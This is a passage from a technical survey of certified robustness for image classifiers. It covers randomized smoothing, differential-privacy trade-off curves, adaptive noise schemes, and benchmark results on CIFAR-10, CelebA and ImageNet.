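In practice, their procedure can certify less than the theorem allows. It estimates only p₁ and sets p₂ = 1 − p₁, as if all the other votes went to a single label, so it requires p₁ to be above one half. If an image gets 45% of the votes for "dog" and at most 10% for any other label, the theorem certifies a radius of 0.58σ, but the procedure certifies nothing. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, found that this matters on ImageNet, where votes spread over 1,000 labels. Some of their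 method's gains were correct predictions with less than half the votes, which the standard procedure counts as uncertified.

### Privacy as a test between two inputs

The Neyman–Pearson lemma also applies in privacy theory. Suppose an observer sees one output of a randomised algorithm and must guess whether the input was x or its neighbour x′. Guessing x′ when the input was x is a false alarm, and guessing x when the input was x′ is a miss. An observer who always guesses x′ never misses but raises a false alarm whenever the input is x. Other rules balance the two errors differently.

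The trade-off function T gives the lowest miss rate that any rule can achieve with a false-alarm rate of at most α. If the two output distributions are identical, the observer can only guess, and T(α) = 1 − α. The further the curve lies below that line, the easier it is to tell the inputs apart. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, used this curve to define privacy. An algorithm is f-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, its trade-off function lies on or above a given curve f. The curve f must be convex, continuous and non-increasing, and lie between 0 and 1 − α.

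Ordinary differential privacy is a special case. As *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) sets out, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private exactly when it is f-DP for one particular curve, which is

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

Apart from the zero, this consists of two straight lines. A diagram in *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) shows them touching a smooth trade-off curve from below, one on each side. Everywhere else the lines lie below the curve, so a proof that uses only the lines gives a weaker guarantee there.

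For Gaussian noise, the full curve has a simple formula. The best rule for telling two Gaussians apart is to guess x′ when the output lies beyond some threshold in the direction of the change. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and the resulting curve is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), with μ = r ÷ σ.

If the change is as long as one standard deviation of the noise, then μ = 1 and G₁(0.05) is 0.74. An observer who accepts false alarms 5% of the time will miss the change at least 74% of the time.

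### Cohen's radius from f-DP

Lyu and colleagues, whose group includes the Lecuyer of PixelDP, proved a robustness condition for any f-DP classifier. If the classifier is f-DP for all changes up to size r, and

f(1 − p₁) > 1 − f(p₂),

then its most likely label is the same on every image within r. Lyu and colleagues state the condition with ≥, which allows an exact tie at the boundary.

The proof treats the classifier's label as evidence in the guessing game. Let "dog" be the top label on x and "cat" any other label.

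1. Take the rule "guess x′ if the label is cat". Its false-alarm rate is the probability of "cat" on x, which is at most p₂. Its miss rate is 1 minus the probability of "cat" on x′. By f-DP and because f never increases, that miss rate is at least f(p₂). The probability of "cat" on x′ is therefore at most 1 − f(p₂).
2. Take the rule "guess x′ if the label is anything but dog". Its false-alarm rate is at most 1 − p₁, and its miss rate is the probability of "dog" on x′. That probability is therefore at least f(1 − p₁).
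3. If f(1 − p₁) is larger than 1 − f(p₂), "dog" is still more likely than "cat" on x′. The argument holds for every rival label, so the prediction does not change.

A rule can also guess x′ with a probability between 0 and 1, so the same proof covers classifiers that average scores instead of votes.

To apply this to an image with Gaussian noise, note that the noisy image is f-DP with the curve G_μ. Post-processing preserves f-DP, so the label that the network computes from the noisy image has the same guarantee. The two sides of the condition become

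G_μ(1 − p₁) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − μ)

1 − G_μ(p₂) = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p₂) − μ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + μ).

The last step uses the symmetry of the Gaussian, which gives 1 − Φ(z) = Φ(−z) and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p). Since Φ is increasing, the condition holds exactly when

Φ⁻¹(p₁) − μ > Φ⁻¹(p₂) + μ

μ < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This is the radius Cohen and colleagues found. Their bounds on the top label and the runner-up are the same two expressions in Φ, so the two proofs agree at every step.

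The curve also shows where PixelDP's certificate loses strength. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a change of 1.28σ, the proof relies on the value of the curve at α = 0.1, which is 0.5. The tangent at that point belongs to the pair ε = 0.82, δ = 0.27. PixelDP could have used this pair, but its condition takes the lower bound on the dog score from the pair's other line, which is only 0.28 at α = 0.1. Using the rule "anything but dog", as in the second step above, gives the bound from the tangent instead.

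For other probabilities, the point of contact moves and the best pair changes. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.1, the proof uses the curve at 0.2 for the top label and at 0.1 for the runner-up, and no single pair gives a bound that touches the curve at both points. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* therefore chooses the best ε separately for each label from the privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ for every ε and contains the same information as the trade-off curve. The first certificates were weak because of how they summarised the noise and applied that summary, not because of the underlying idea that a private classifier is robust.

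### A common framework for the certificates

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) had already shown how to treat several of these proofs as versions of one optimisation problem. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of the ratio of their probabilities. The f is unrelated to the f in f-DP. The method replaces the set of noise distributions an attacker can produce with a larger, simpler set containing every distribution within a stated divergence of the original noise. If the label stays the same for every distribution in the larger set, it also stays the same for every distribution the attacker can produce.

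This is useful because the problem has only three unknowns, however large the image. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the top label, the runner-up and everything else after the attack. They must add up to 1, and their divergence from the original values p₁, p₂ and 1 − p₁ − p₂ must not exceed the bound for the noise. A convex solver finds the smallest possible a − b under these constraints. If this minimum is not negative, no other label can overtake the top one.

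The choice of divergence determines the strength of the certificate. A single constraint on the Rényi divergence of order α gives the radius of Li and colleagues. As α approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the radius for class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is 1.01σ.

Differential privacy corresponds to the hockey-stick divergence, named after the shape of its convex function, which is flat at first and then rises in a straight line. For a given ε, the divergence adds up the amount by which P exceeds e^ε × Q, over all the outcomes where it does. Its largest value over all neighbouring inputs is the smallest δ for which an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private. Each (ε, δ) pair gives one hockey-stick constraint, and the constraints for all values of ε together reproduce the trade-off curve and the Neyman–Pearson radius. With the pair ε = 0.82 and δ = 0.27, the solver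 limits the cat probability to 0.1 × 2.27 + 0.27, or 0.5. Since the probabilities of the two labels must add up to 1, it also keeps the dog probability at 0.5 or above, so the user does not have to supply the "not dog" argument separately.

The full set of hockey-stick constraints can be hard to compute, so some certificates use weaker ones. The Neyman–Pearson argument requires finding where the likelihood ratio is high, which is simple for a shifted Gaussian but can be intractable for noise with many random parts. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, single out hockey-stick divergences because they characterise tight certificates and Rényi divergences because they combine easily across independent sources of noise. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and Limitations of Randomized Smoothing for Robustness Guarantees*, extended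 the work of Li and colleagues by studying how the choice of divergence affects the guarantee. *CRFL* (2021), a defence for models that many parties train together, adds noise to the model's parameters instead of the input and uses a Kullback–Leibler bound.

Lyu and colleagues point out that any of these divergences can be calculated from the trade-off curve. Many different curves can give the same value of a single divergence, so that value is not enough to recover the curve.

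### What "tight" leaves out

Cohen's radius is the best possible given only p₁ and p₂. Dvijotham and colleagues called certification from such limited knowledge "information-limited". A particular network's true robust radius may be much larger.

The bound is exact when the base classifier separates two labels with a single flat boundary. Smoothing then leaves its predictions unchanged, and the certified radius equals the distance from the image to the boundary, so a slightly longer change in the right direction alters the label. Cohen and colleagues note that this sense of "tight" differs from the one in their general theorem, which shows only that some classifier with the observed probabilities fails just beyond the radius, not necessarily the one being certified.

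They also constructed an example at the opposite extreme. Take an image with a single brightness value, which can be any real number, and a base classifier that outputs "cat" within 0.61σ of some central value and "dog" everywhere else. At the centre, adding Gaussian noise gives a value in the "cat" interval 46% of the time, so "dog" has a probability of 54% and is the smoothed classifier's output. Moving the input in either direction makes the noisy value land in the interval less often, which raises the probability of "dog". The smoothed classifier therefore outputs "dog" for every possible input, and its true robust radius is infinite. The certified radius at the centre is only 0.1σ, and adjusting the width of the interval can make it arbitrarily small.

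The certificate is so small because a classifier with a flat boundary 0.1σ away would also produce a probability of 54%, and that classifier is fragile. A user could distinguish the two classifiers by measuring how the probability of "dog" changes with the input. Its slope is zero at the centre of the interval, but near the flat boundary it changes by about 4 percentage points for every 0.1σ. A certificate that used the slope could rule out the flat boundary and cover a larger change. A sharper privacy analysis could not, because a privacy guarantee describes the noise and is the same for every network applied after the noise.

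## What does the privacy view still offer once direct proofs exist?

When a defence adds noise to an image only once, f-DP gives the same radius as the Neyman–Pearson argument, so a designer gains nothing from the privacy view. It helps when a defence works in several steps and each step depends on the noisy results of earlier ones. Privacy researchers already had composition rules for such procedures, because an analyst usually chooses the next database query after seeing the last answer. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues used these rules to certify classifiers that adapt to each image.

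### Why the clean image cannot set the noise level

Using one noise level, σ, for every image works badly for some of them. A small σ limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ even when all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image are labeled "dog", because a finite sample isn't enough to show that the true probability is 1. But a large σ can greatly reduce accuracy on some classes. In one earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on cats fell from 67% to 22% when σ rose from 0.12 to 1.

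In 2020 and 2021, several groups therefore chose σ separately for each test image. They searched for the value that gave the largest certified radius and put it into Cohen's formula. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) objected in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that these certificates were invalid. Cohen's proof assumes that the original and altered images receive the same noise. If σ depends on the image, the altered image gets its own σ, and the formula does not guarantee that image's label.

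An example shows how this can fail. Take an image with a single brightness value, and a base classifier that outputs "cat" between 0.4 and 0.6 and "dog" everywhere else. Suppose the rule sets σ = 1 for the input 0 and σ = 0.05 for the input 0.5. At 0, "dog" has a probability of 93%, and the formula gives a radius of 1.47. At 0.5, well within that radius, "cat" has a probability of 95%.

Súkeník and colleagues calculated how little σ must vary for a certificate to remain possible, and the limit is strict for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise contains 3,072 separate draws, enough to estimate σ accurately. A worst-case classifier can then react to the noise level itself. If the top label has a probability of 0.999 and σ at the altered image is less than 95.3% of σ at the original, no certificate is possible, however close the two images are. For an ImageNet-sized image,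 the limit is 99.4%.

They also built a valid method within these limits. It adds slightly more noise to images far from the training data, and the noise level σ changes by at most 1% or 2% per unit of ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it certified more than fixed noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally less at 0.5. Its effect on ordinary accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

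Another repair divides the space of images into regions and keeps σ constant within each one. The method creates and stores these regions as test images arrive, so the classifier depends on the order of its inputs. Súkeník and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by choosing the order. A face-recognition camera at a secure building also could not restart safely, because restarting would erase the regions its earlier certificates depend on. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns again about the original mistake.

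### Combining several noisy steps

In privacy terms, the mistake is to use information from the image without adding noise. A defence can instead base its choice on a noisy copy of the image and include that copy when calculating the total guarantee.

Lyu and colleagues call this Adaptive Randomized Smoothing. Each step computes something from the image and from the outputs of earlier steps, then adds Gaussian noise. The computation can be any function, as long as a change of ℓ2 length r in the image moves its result by at most r when the earlier outputs stay the same. With noise of standard deviation σᵢ, step i is then f-DP with the Gaussian curve for μᵢ = r ÷ σᵢ. For Gaussian steps, the composition rule is

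μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²) = r · √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₖ²).

This is the guarantee of a single step whose noise has variance 1 ÷ Σ(1/σᵢ²). The label that a network computes from all k outputs has the same guarantee by post-processing, and the f-DP robustness condition gives the certified radius

R = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) ÷ (2√(Σ 1/σᵢ²)).

Suppose the first step has σ₁ = 1 and the second has σ₂ = 0.75. The sum of 1/σ² over the two steps is 1 + 1.78 = 2.78, so together they give the same certificate as one step with σ = 1/√2.78 = 0.6. If "dog" wins 90% of the runs and "cat" 10%, the certified radius is 1.28 × 0.6 = 0.77. For a change of length 0.6, the two steps have μ₁ = 0.6 and μ₂ = 0.8, which combine to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. Adding μ₁ and μ₂ directly would give 1.4 and shrink the certified radius to 0.55.

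In this accounting, letting the second step depend on the first does not reduce the certified radius for given vote shares. If both steps just added noise to the whole image, and the second ignored the first, the best way to combine the two copies would be a weighted average, with weights of 0.36 and 0.64, and the noise in that average would have a standard deviation of exactly 0.6. A defence that uses the first copy to decide what to compute in the second gets the same radius as this average.

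Cohen's proof doesn't extend easily to this setting because it relies on the attack shifting a single Gaussian without changing its shape. Here the centre of the second output depends on the first output through a neural network, so the worst-case classifier may not have a flat boundary. The composition rule avoids this problem because it only requires a guarantee for each step with the earlier outputs held fixed.

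### A mask against ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attack of size r on an image with d values can have an ℓ2 length of r√d, so Gaussian smoothing certifies less against ℓ∞ attacks as images grow. Lyu and colleagues used a two-step defense that aims to remove the irrelevant parts of the image so that the attacker has fewer values to change.

1. The defence adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the whole image. A small network turns this noisy copy into a mask w, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1.
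2. The defence multiplies the original image by the mask and adds noise again. An ℓ∞ attack of size r can now change the masked image by an ℓ2 length of at most r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of the mask over all d values. The noise can therefore shrink from σ₂ to σ₂‖w‖/√d without weakening the guarantee.
3. The classifier receives a weighted average of both noisy copies. The whole procedure runs many times with new noise, so the mask varies from run to run.

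When a 32 × 32 photograph sits inside a 96 × 96 image, it holds one ninth of the values, so a perfect mask cuts the second step's noise to a third. In all their experiments, Lyu and colleagues split the guarantee equally, with σ₁ = σ₂ = √2σ. For σ = 1, the noise is 1.41 in the first copy and 0.47 in the second. Averaging the two leaves 0.45 on the photograph, compared with 1 for ordinary smoothing with the same guarantee. If the mask keeps everything, the averaged noise is 1 again, and the guarantee is unchanged.

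Against ℓ2 attacks, the mask does not reduce the sensitivity of the image, because the attacker can put the entire change into the pixels that the mask keeps.

### What the mask gained in experiments

Lyu and colleagues designed the first benchmark to reward adaptation. They placed CIFAR-10 photographs at random positions along the edges of larger, unrelated background images. They compared their method with Cohen's, with a mask learned in training and then fixed, with UniCR (a 2022 method that learns the shape of the noise during training), and with the gentle variation of Súkeník and colleagues. These are the percentages of 200 test images that each method classified correctly at σ = 1, averaged over three training runs.

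| Image width in pixels | Cohen and colleagues | Fixed mask | UniCR | Súkeník and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0 | 47.3 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 44.3 | 34.1 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.5 | 50.4 |
| 96 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 41.3 | 10.4 | 56.3 |

The adaptive method's lead over the best alternative grows from 1.3 points without a background to 15 points with the largest one. The method does better on the largest images than on the plain photographs because the mask removes more noise from the larger images, but the same σ also certifies an ℓ∞ change only a third as large on them.

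The second test used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. The task was to tell whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Random cropping to 160 × 160 pixels moved the mouth around, so no fixed mask could isolate it. At σ = 1, accuracy rose from 83.3% with Cohen's method to 91.0%. Certified accuracy rose much more, from 45.0% to 79.3% at σ = 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, which is about one brightness step out of 255.

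On unmodified ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, from 48.9% to 50.5% at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.001. Ordinary accuracy improved by less than a point at the two higher noise levels and fell from 66.5% to 65.7% at σ = 0.25.

The small ImageNet gain suggests that the large gains depend on images with a lot of irrelevant content. Under the composition rule, adapting to the first noisy copy does not weaken the guarantee, but that copy must still contain enough information to be useful. With an equal split, a mask that keeps half the pixels lowers the averaged noise by only 18%, compared with 55% for one that keeps a ninth. The network also has to find the relevant half in a copy with 41% more noise than ordinary smoothing uses.

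Part of the benefit also disappears in certification, because the standard procedure requires the winning class to get more than half the votes. At σ = 1, accuracy rises from 47.9% to 53.8% without that requirement, but by only 0.9 points with it. The method also takes about twice as long, 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 12.

### Privacy filters

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing lets the computation in each step depend on earlier results, but the designer has to fix every σᵢ in advance. The mask changes the noise in the second step, but it changes the sensitivity in the same proportion, so μ₂ stays fixed. With a privacy filter, the designer fixes only a total μ, and each μᵢ can depend on the earlier outputs. The filter adds up the μᵢ² and blocks any step that would take the sum above μ². Privacy researchers have proved that the whole procedure then satisfies the Gaussian guarantee for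 μ.

A defence that should give the same certificate as noise with σ = 0.6 has a budget of 1/0.6² = 2.78. A first noisy copy with σ₁ = 1 uses 1.00 and leaves 1.78. The defence can then decide how to use the rest based on that copy, without changing the certificate. If the copy is clear, it can take one step with σ = 0.75. If the copy is ambiguous, it can take two steps with σ = 1.06 each and use the first to plan the second.

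*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies filters to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Earlier defences add noise to the image and use a diffusion model to remove it before classification. The adaptive version starts from pure noise instead. At each step the model predicts a clean image, the defence moves that prediction towards the real image, and the model's usual random noise hides part of what the real image contributed. The model sets the amount of noise for each pixel during the process, so the σᵢ can't be fixed in advance. A filter tracks each pixel's budget. Once the budget runs out, the procedure stops using the real image, and the remaining steps count as post-processing. The certified radius is Cohen's formula with the total σ.

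Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested this on 250 ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracy at radius zero, in percent. DensePure is an earlier, non-adaptive defence that also removes noise in several steps. "Five votes" means the defence completes the cleaning five times for each noisy start and takes the majority label.

| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, one cleaning step | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
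| DensePure | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive, one cleaning step after the budget runs out | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

Each image counts for 0.4 points, so with five votes the adaptive method beats DensePure by only three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2, too few to show an advantage. The comparison without votes is more encouraging. At σ = 1.5, the adaptive method with one final cleaning step certifies 12 more images than DensePure and 16 more than the non-adaptive one-step method, and it avoids the extra computation of voting. Adaptation does not help at σ = 1. The ordinary noisy image is already clear enough at that level, while the adaptive method mixes in the model's predictions and may turn a blurry image of a dog into a sharp image of a cat.

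Anyone who implements the method should also check the starting budget. The published pseudocode sets it to 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1, but at σ = 2 the pseudocode's budget is twice what the proof permits.

### Choosing the noise level without privacy theory

A defence that only chooses σ for each image does not need composition. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that Cohen's certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified radius, even if it varies elsewhere. One smoothed classifier chooses the noise level, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and Cohen's formula certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using the chosen noise level. If the choice of σ is certified to a radius of 0.8 and the label to 0.6, the final radius is 0.6, the smaller of the two.

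This works because the first stage has only a few possible answers, so a majority vote can select one. A mask for a 96 × 96 image has 9,216 weights and differs from run to run, so no vote could show that it stays the same under attack. Composition doesn't require the mask to stay the same. Sun and colleagues criticise the two-step method of Lyu and colleagues for failing to generalise to ℓ2 attacks. This is a fair criticism of the mask but not of the theorem behind it, which is about ℓ2 changes.

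The results also show that a well-chosen fixed σ is hard to beat. On ImageNet, the dual method of Sun and colleagues certifies 60.6% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for the best earlier method with varying noise. But they also report 64.4% and 52.4% for an existing classifier with σ fixed at 0.5. That classifier stays ahead of the dual method up to radius 1.5. At radius 2 it certifies nothing, while the dual method certifies 17.0% of images and a fixed σ of 1 certifies 24.0%.

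## How large are the changes that can be certified on images?

Existing certificates for photographs cover only small changes. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 59% of ImageNet test images against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.09. A classifier in a 2025 comparison certified 52% against changes of up to 1. An ℓ2 change of 1 could move a single colour value from 0 to 1, or shift every value in a 224 × 224 image by less than one brightness step out of 255.

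### The first certificates on ImageNet

Lecuyer and colleagues trained a separate PixelDP network for each of several attack sizes L, using noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5 × L. The table lists the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers taken from the street, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | No defence | L = 0.03 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1 |
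|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 11 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 96.1 | 93.1 | 79.6 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 | 44.3 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 93.3 | 87.0 | 70.9 | 44.3 |
| ImageNet | 77.5 | – | 68.3 | 57.7 | 37.7 |

The 11% on MNIST is about what random guessing among ten digits would give. On ImageNet, the network with L = 0.1 reached 59% certified accuracy at radius 0.09, and the one with L = 0.3 reached 40% at radius 0.2.

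The networks withstood much larger attacks than could be certified. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with the best method of the time, averaging its gradients over 20 noise draws to keep the randomness from weakening the attack. At an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 11%, while the network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At 1.5, the undefended classifier's accuracy was 0% and the defended network's was 30%. A stronger attack might have done more damage, so these figures are upper limits on the network's robustness. But the gap between the certified size of 0.09 and the attack size of 1.5 suggested that a better proof could certify much larger changes.

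### From a radius of 0.1 to a radius of 1

Cohen and colleagues confirmed this in 2019 with their half-space proof. They certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 using noise of σ = 0.25, about what PixelDP used for L = 0.1. Their classifier was 67% accurate on unaltered images and PixelDP's was 68.3% accurate, so little of the gain came from a better network.

The proof already gives the largest radius possible for given vote shares, so later work improved the base classifier instead. When the classifier recognises the object under heavy noise more often, the top label gets a larger share of the votes and the certified radius grows.

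Salman and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used adversarial training. They searched for small changes to the training images that would fool the smoothed classifier, averaging gradients over several noise draws, and then trained the base classifier to label noisy copies of the changed images correctly. This lowered accuracy on unaltered images somewhat but raised certified accuracy at larger radii.

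Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, ran one denoising step of a diffusion model on each noisy copy of the image and passed the result to a classifier that had not been trained on noisy images. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, and both can be models that others have already trained.

A separate line of work uses no noise. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs for two images are never further apart than the images are. If such a network outputs a single score whose sign gives the label, the certified radius is the absolute value of that score. It is difficult to limit how much each layer stretches its input without making the network too rigid to learn. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep every weight matrix orthogonal, which means it can rotate its input but not stretch it, and replace convolutions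 with operations that move features one position horizontally or vertically. They scaled this design to two billion parameters.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent at five ℓ2 radii. The 2019 ImageNet results are the original ones. Sun and colleagues reran the diffusion method for their own comparison, and the first CIFAR-10 row is a rerun from 2026. A dash means no figure is available for that radius.

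| Dataset | Method | Base classifier | Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.5 | 54 | 49 | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model and BEiT | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model and BEiT | 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
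| ImageNet | Sun and colleagues | Diffusion model and BEiT | 0.5 or 1 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | LipNeXt | none | 41.0 | – | 22.4 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | – | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model and ViT | 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model and ViT | 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
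| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues | Diffusion model and ViT | 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The ResNets are convolutional networks, while BEiT and ViT are transformers. Part of the diffusion method's lead comes from using these newer and larger models. On ImageNet, its denoiser has 552 million parameters and its classifier has 305 million.

At radius 1.5, adversarial training from 2019 still does slightly better than the diffusion method, but part of the difference may come from the number of draws. Certifying a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5 requires showing that the top label's probability is at least 99.87%. This allows about 100 wrong votes in the 100,000 draws of the older experiments, but only 3 in the 10,000 that Sun and colleagues used.

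LipNeXt certifies less than half as many ImageNet images at radius 1 as the diffusion method. A version that Hu and colleagues trained for smaller changes certifies 41.2% at radius 0.14, close to PixelDP's 2018 result at radius 0.2. However, LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic and need no sampling. The gap between LipNeXt and the diffusion method is also much narrower on small images. With extra training images from a diffusion model, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42 and classifies 92.7% correctly without an attack. Diffusion smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, but classifies only 86.6% correctly without an attack.

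### The noise level decides which radii are possible

In the CIFAR-10 rows, the best σ increases with the radius. The classifier with σ = 0.25 has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5, the one with σ = 0.5 has the highest at 1 and 1.5, and only the one with σ = 1 certifies any images at 2.

Small noise does not work at large radii because a finite sample limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 draws the limit is 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. A thousand times as many draws would raise it only to 4.8σ. Larger noise allows larger radii but destroys detail that the classifier needs, so accuracy at radius zero falls from 86.6% to 48.0% as σ goes from 0.25 to 1.

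Sun and colleagues found that the best noise level, σ, varies widely from one CIFAR-10 image to the next, so their dual method uses one smoothed classifier to pick σ for a second. After fine-tuning, it certifies 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2. A fixed σ of 0.25 certifies more images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 2, while a fixed σ of 1 certifies fewer at both. The dual method is therefore useful to someone who wants one classifier for a wide range of radii. For radius 0.5 alone, a fixed σ of either 0.25 or 0.5 works better.

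The dual method's advantage over σ = 1 also depends on the fine-tuning. When Sun and colleagues used the same ready-made classifier for every method, the dual method certified 3.5% at radius 2, compared with 4.9% for σ = 1. Choosing the noise level also adds errors, because the first classifier sometimes picks the wrong level, and sometimes picks the right one but cannot certify that choice at a large enough radius.

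### What a certificate costs

PixelDP barely slowed training, but it made prediction much slower. A training step on CIFAR-10 took at most 0.66 seconds instead of 0.65. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 noise draws to certify one image, which took 0.42 seconds, or 42 times as long as a single prediction. Finding the top label without a certificate took about 25 draws and tripled the prediction time.

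Researchers now use larger networks and far more draws, partly because the number of draws limits the radius they can certify. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) timed the standard procedure with 100,000 draws on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. It took 9.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 123.5 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take one card 71 days, so researchers usually certify a few hundred. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, one CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds even with a small network.

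The draws are independent, so a user with many graphics cards can run them in parallel. A user can also stop once the answer is clear by using a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often somebody checks it. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a number of draws fixed in advance. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, a 2024 confidence-sequence method by Voráček took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, while the full procedure took 123.5. The method certified 45.6% of images at radius 0.5, and the full procedure certified 45.4%.

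Lin and colleagues want to avoid the noisy runs altogether. Their method works as follows.

1. It runs the network once on the clean image and calculates how the features before the last layer respond to tiny changes in each pixel value.
2. It assumes that they respond in the same proportion to large changes. Gaussian noise on the image then produces scores that are roughly Gaussian, and the method can calculate their mean and spread.
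3. It approximates the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of numbers that add up to 1.
4. It draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, counts how often the top label comes first, and puts a lower confidence bound on this share into Cohen's formula.

Sampling from a Dirichlet distribution takes little compute. The time falls to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, and to 1.4 seconds on the Raspberry Pi.

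The confidence bound covers only the sampling in the last step, not the error from treating the network as linear. The paper's theorem does not bound that error either, because it compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian approximation, not with the network. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and there is no reason to expect a deep network to be close to linear over that distance.

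Lin and colleagues' own results show how large the error can be. For a network trained without noise, they report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero, while direct sampling gives 8.4%. Both figures are meant to be the share of images on which the correct label gets more than half the noisy votes. With 100,000 draws, direct sampling measures the vote share on an image to within a fraction of a percentage point. Its figure must therefore be close to the truth, and Cohen's guarantee does not apply to the faster method's radii.

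### Small changes to every pixel

Cullen, Montague and colleagues show in *Position* (2025) that, for an image with d values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R ÷ √d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.0026 per value, which is less than one brightness step (0.0039).

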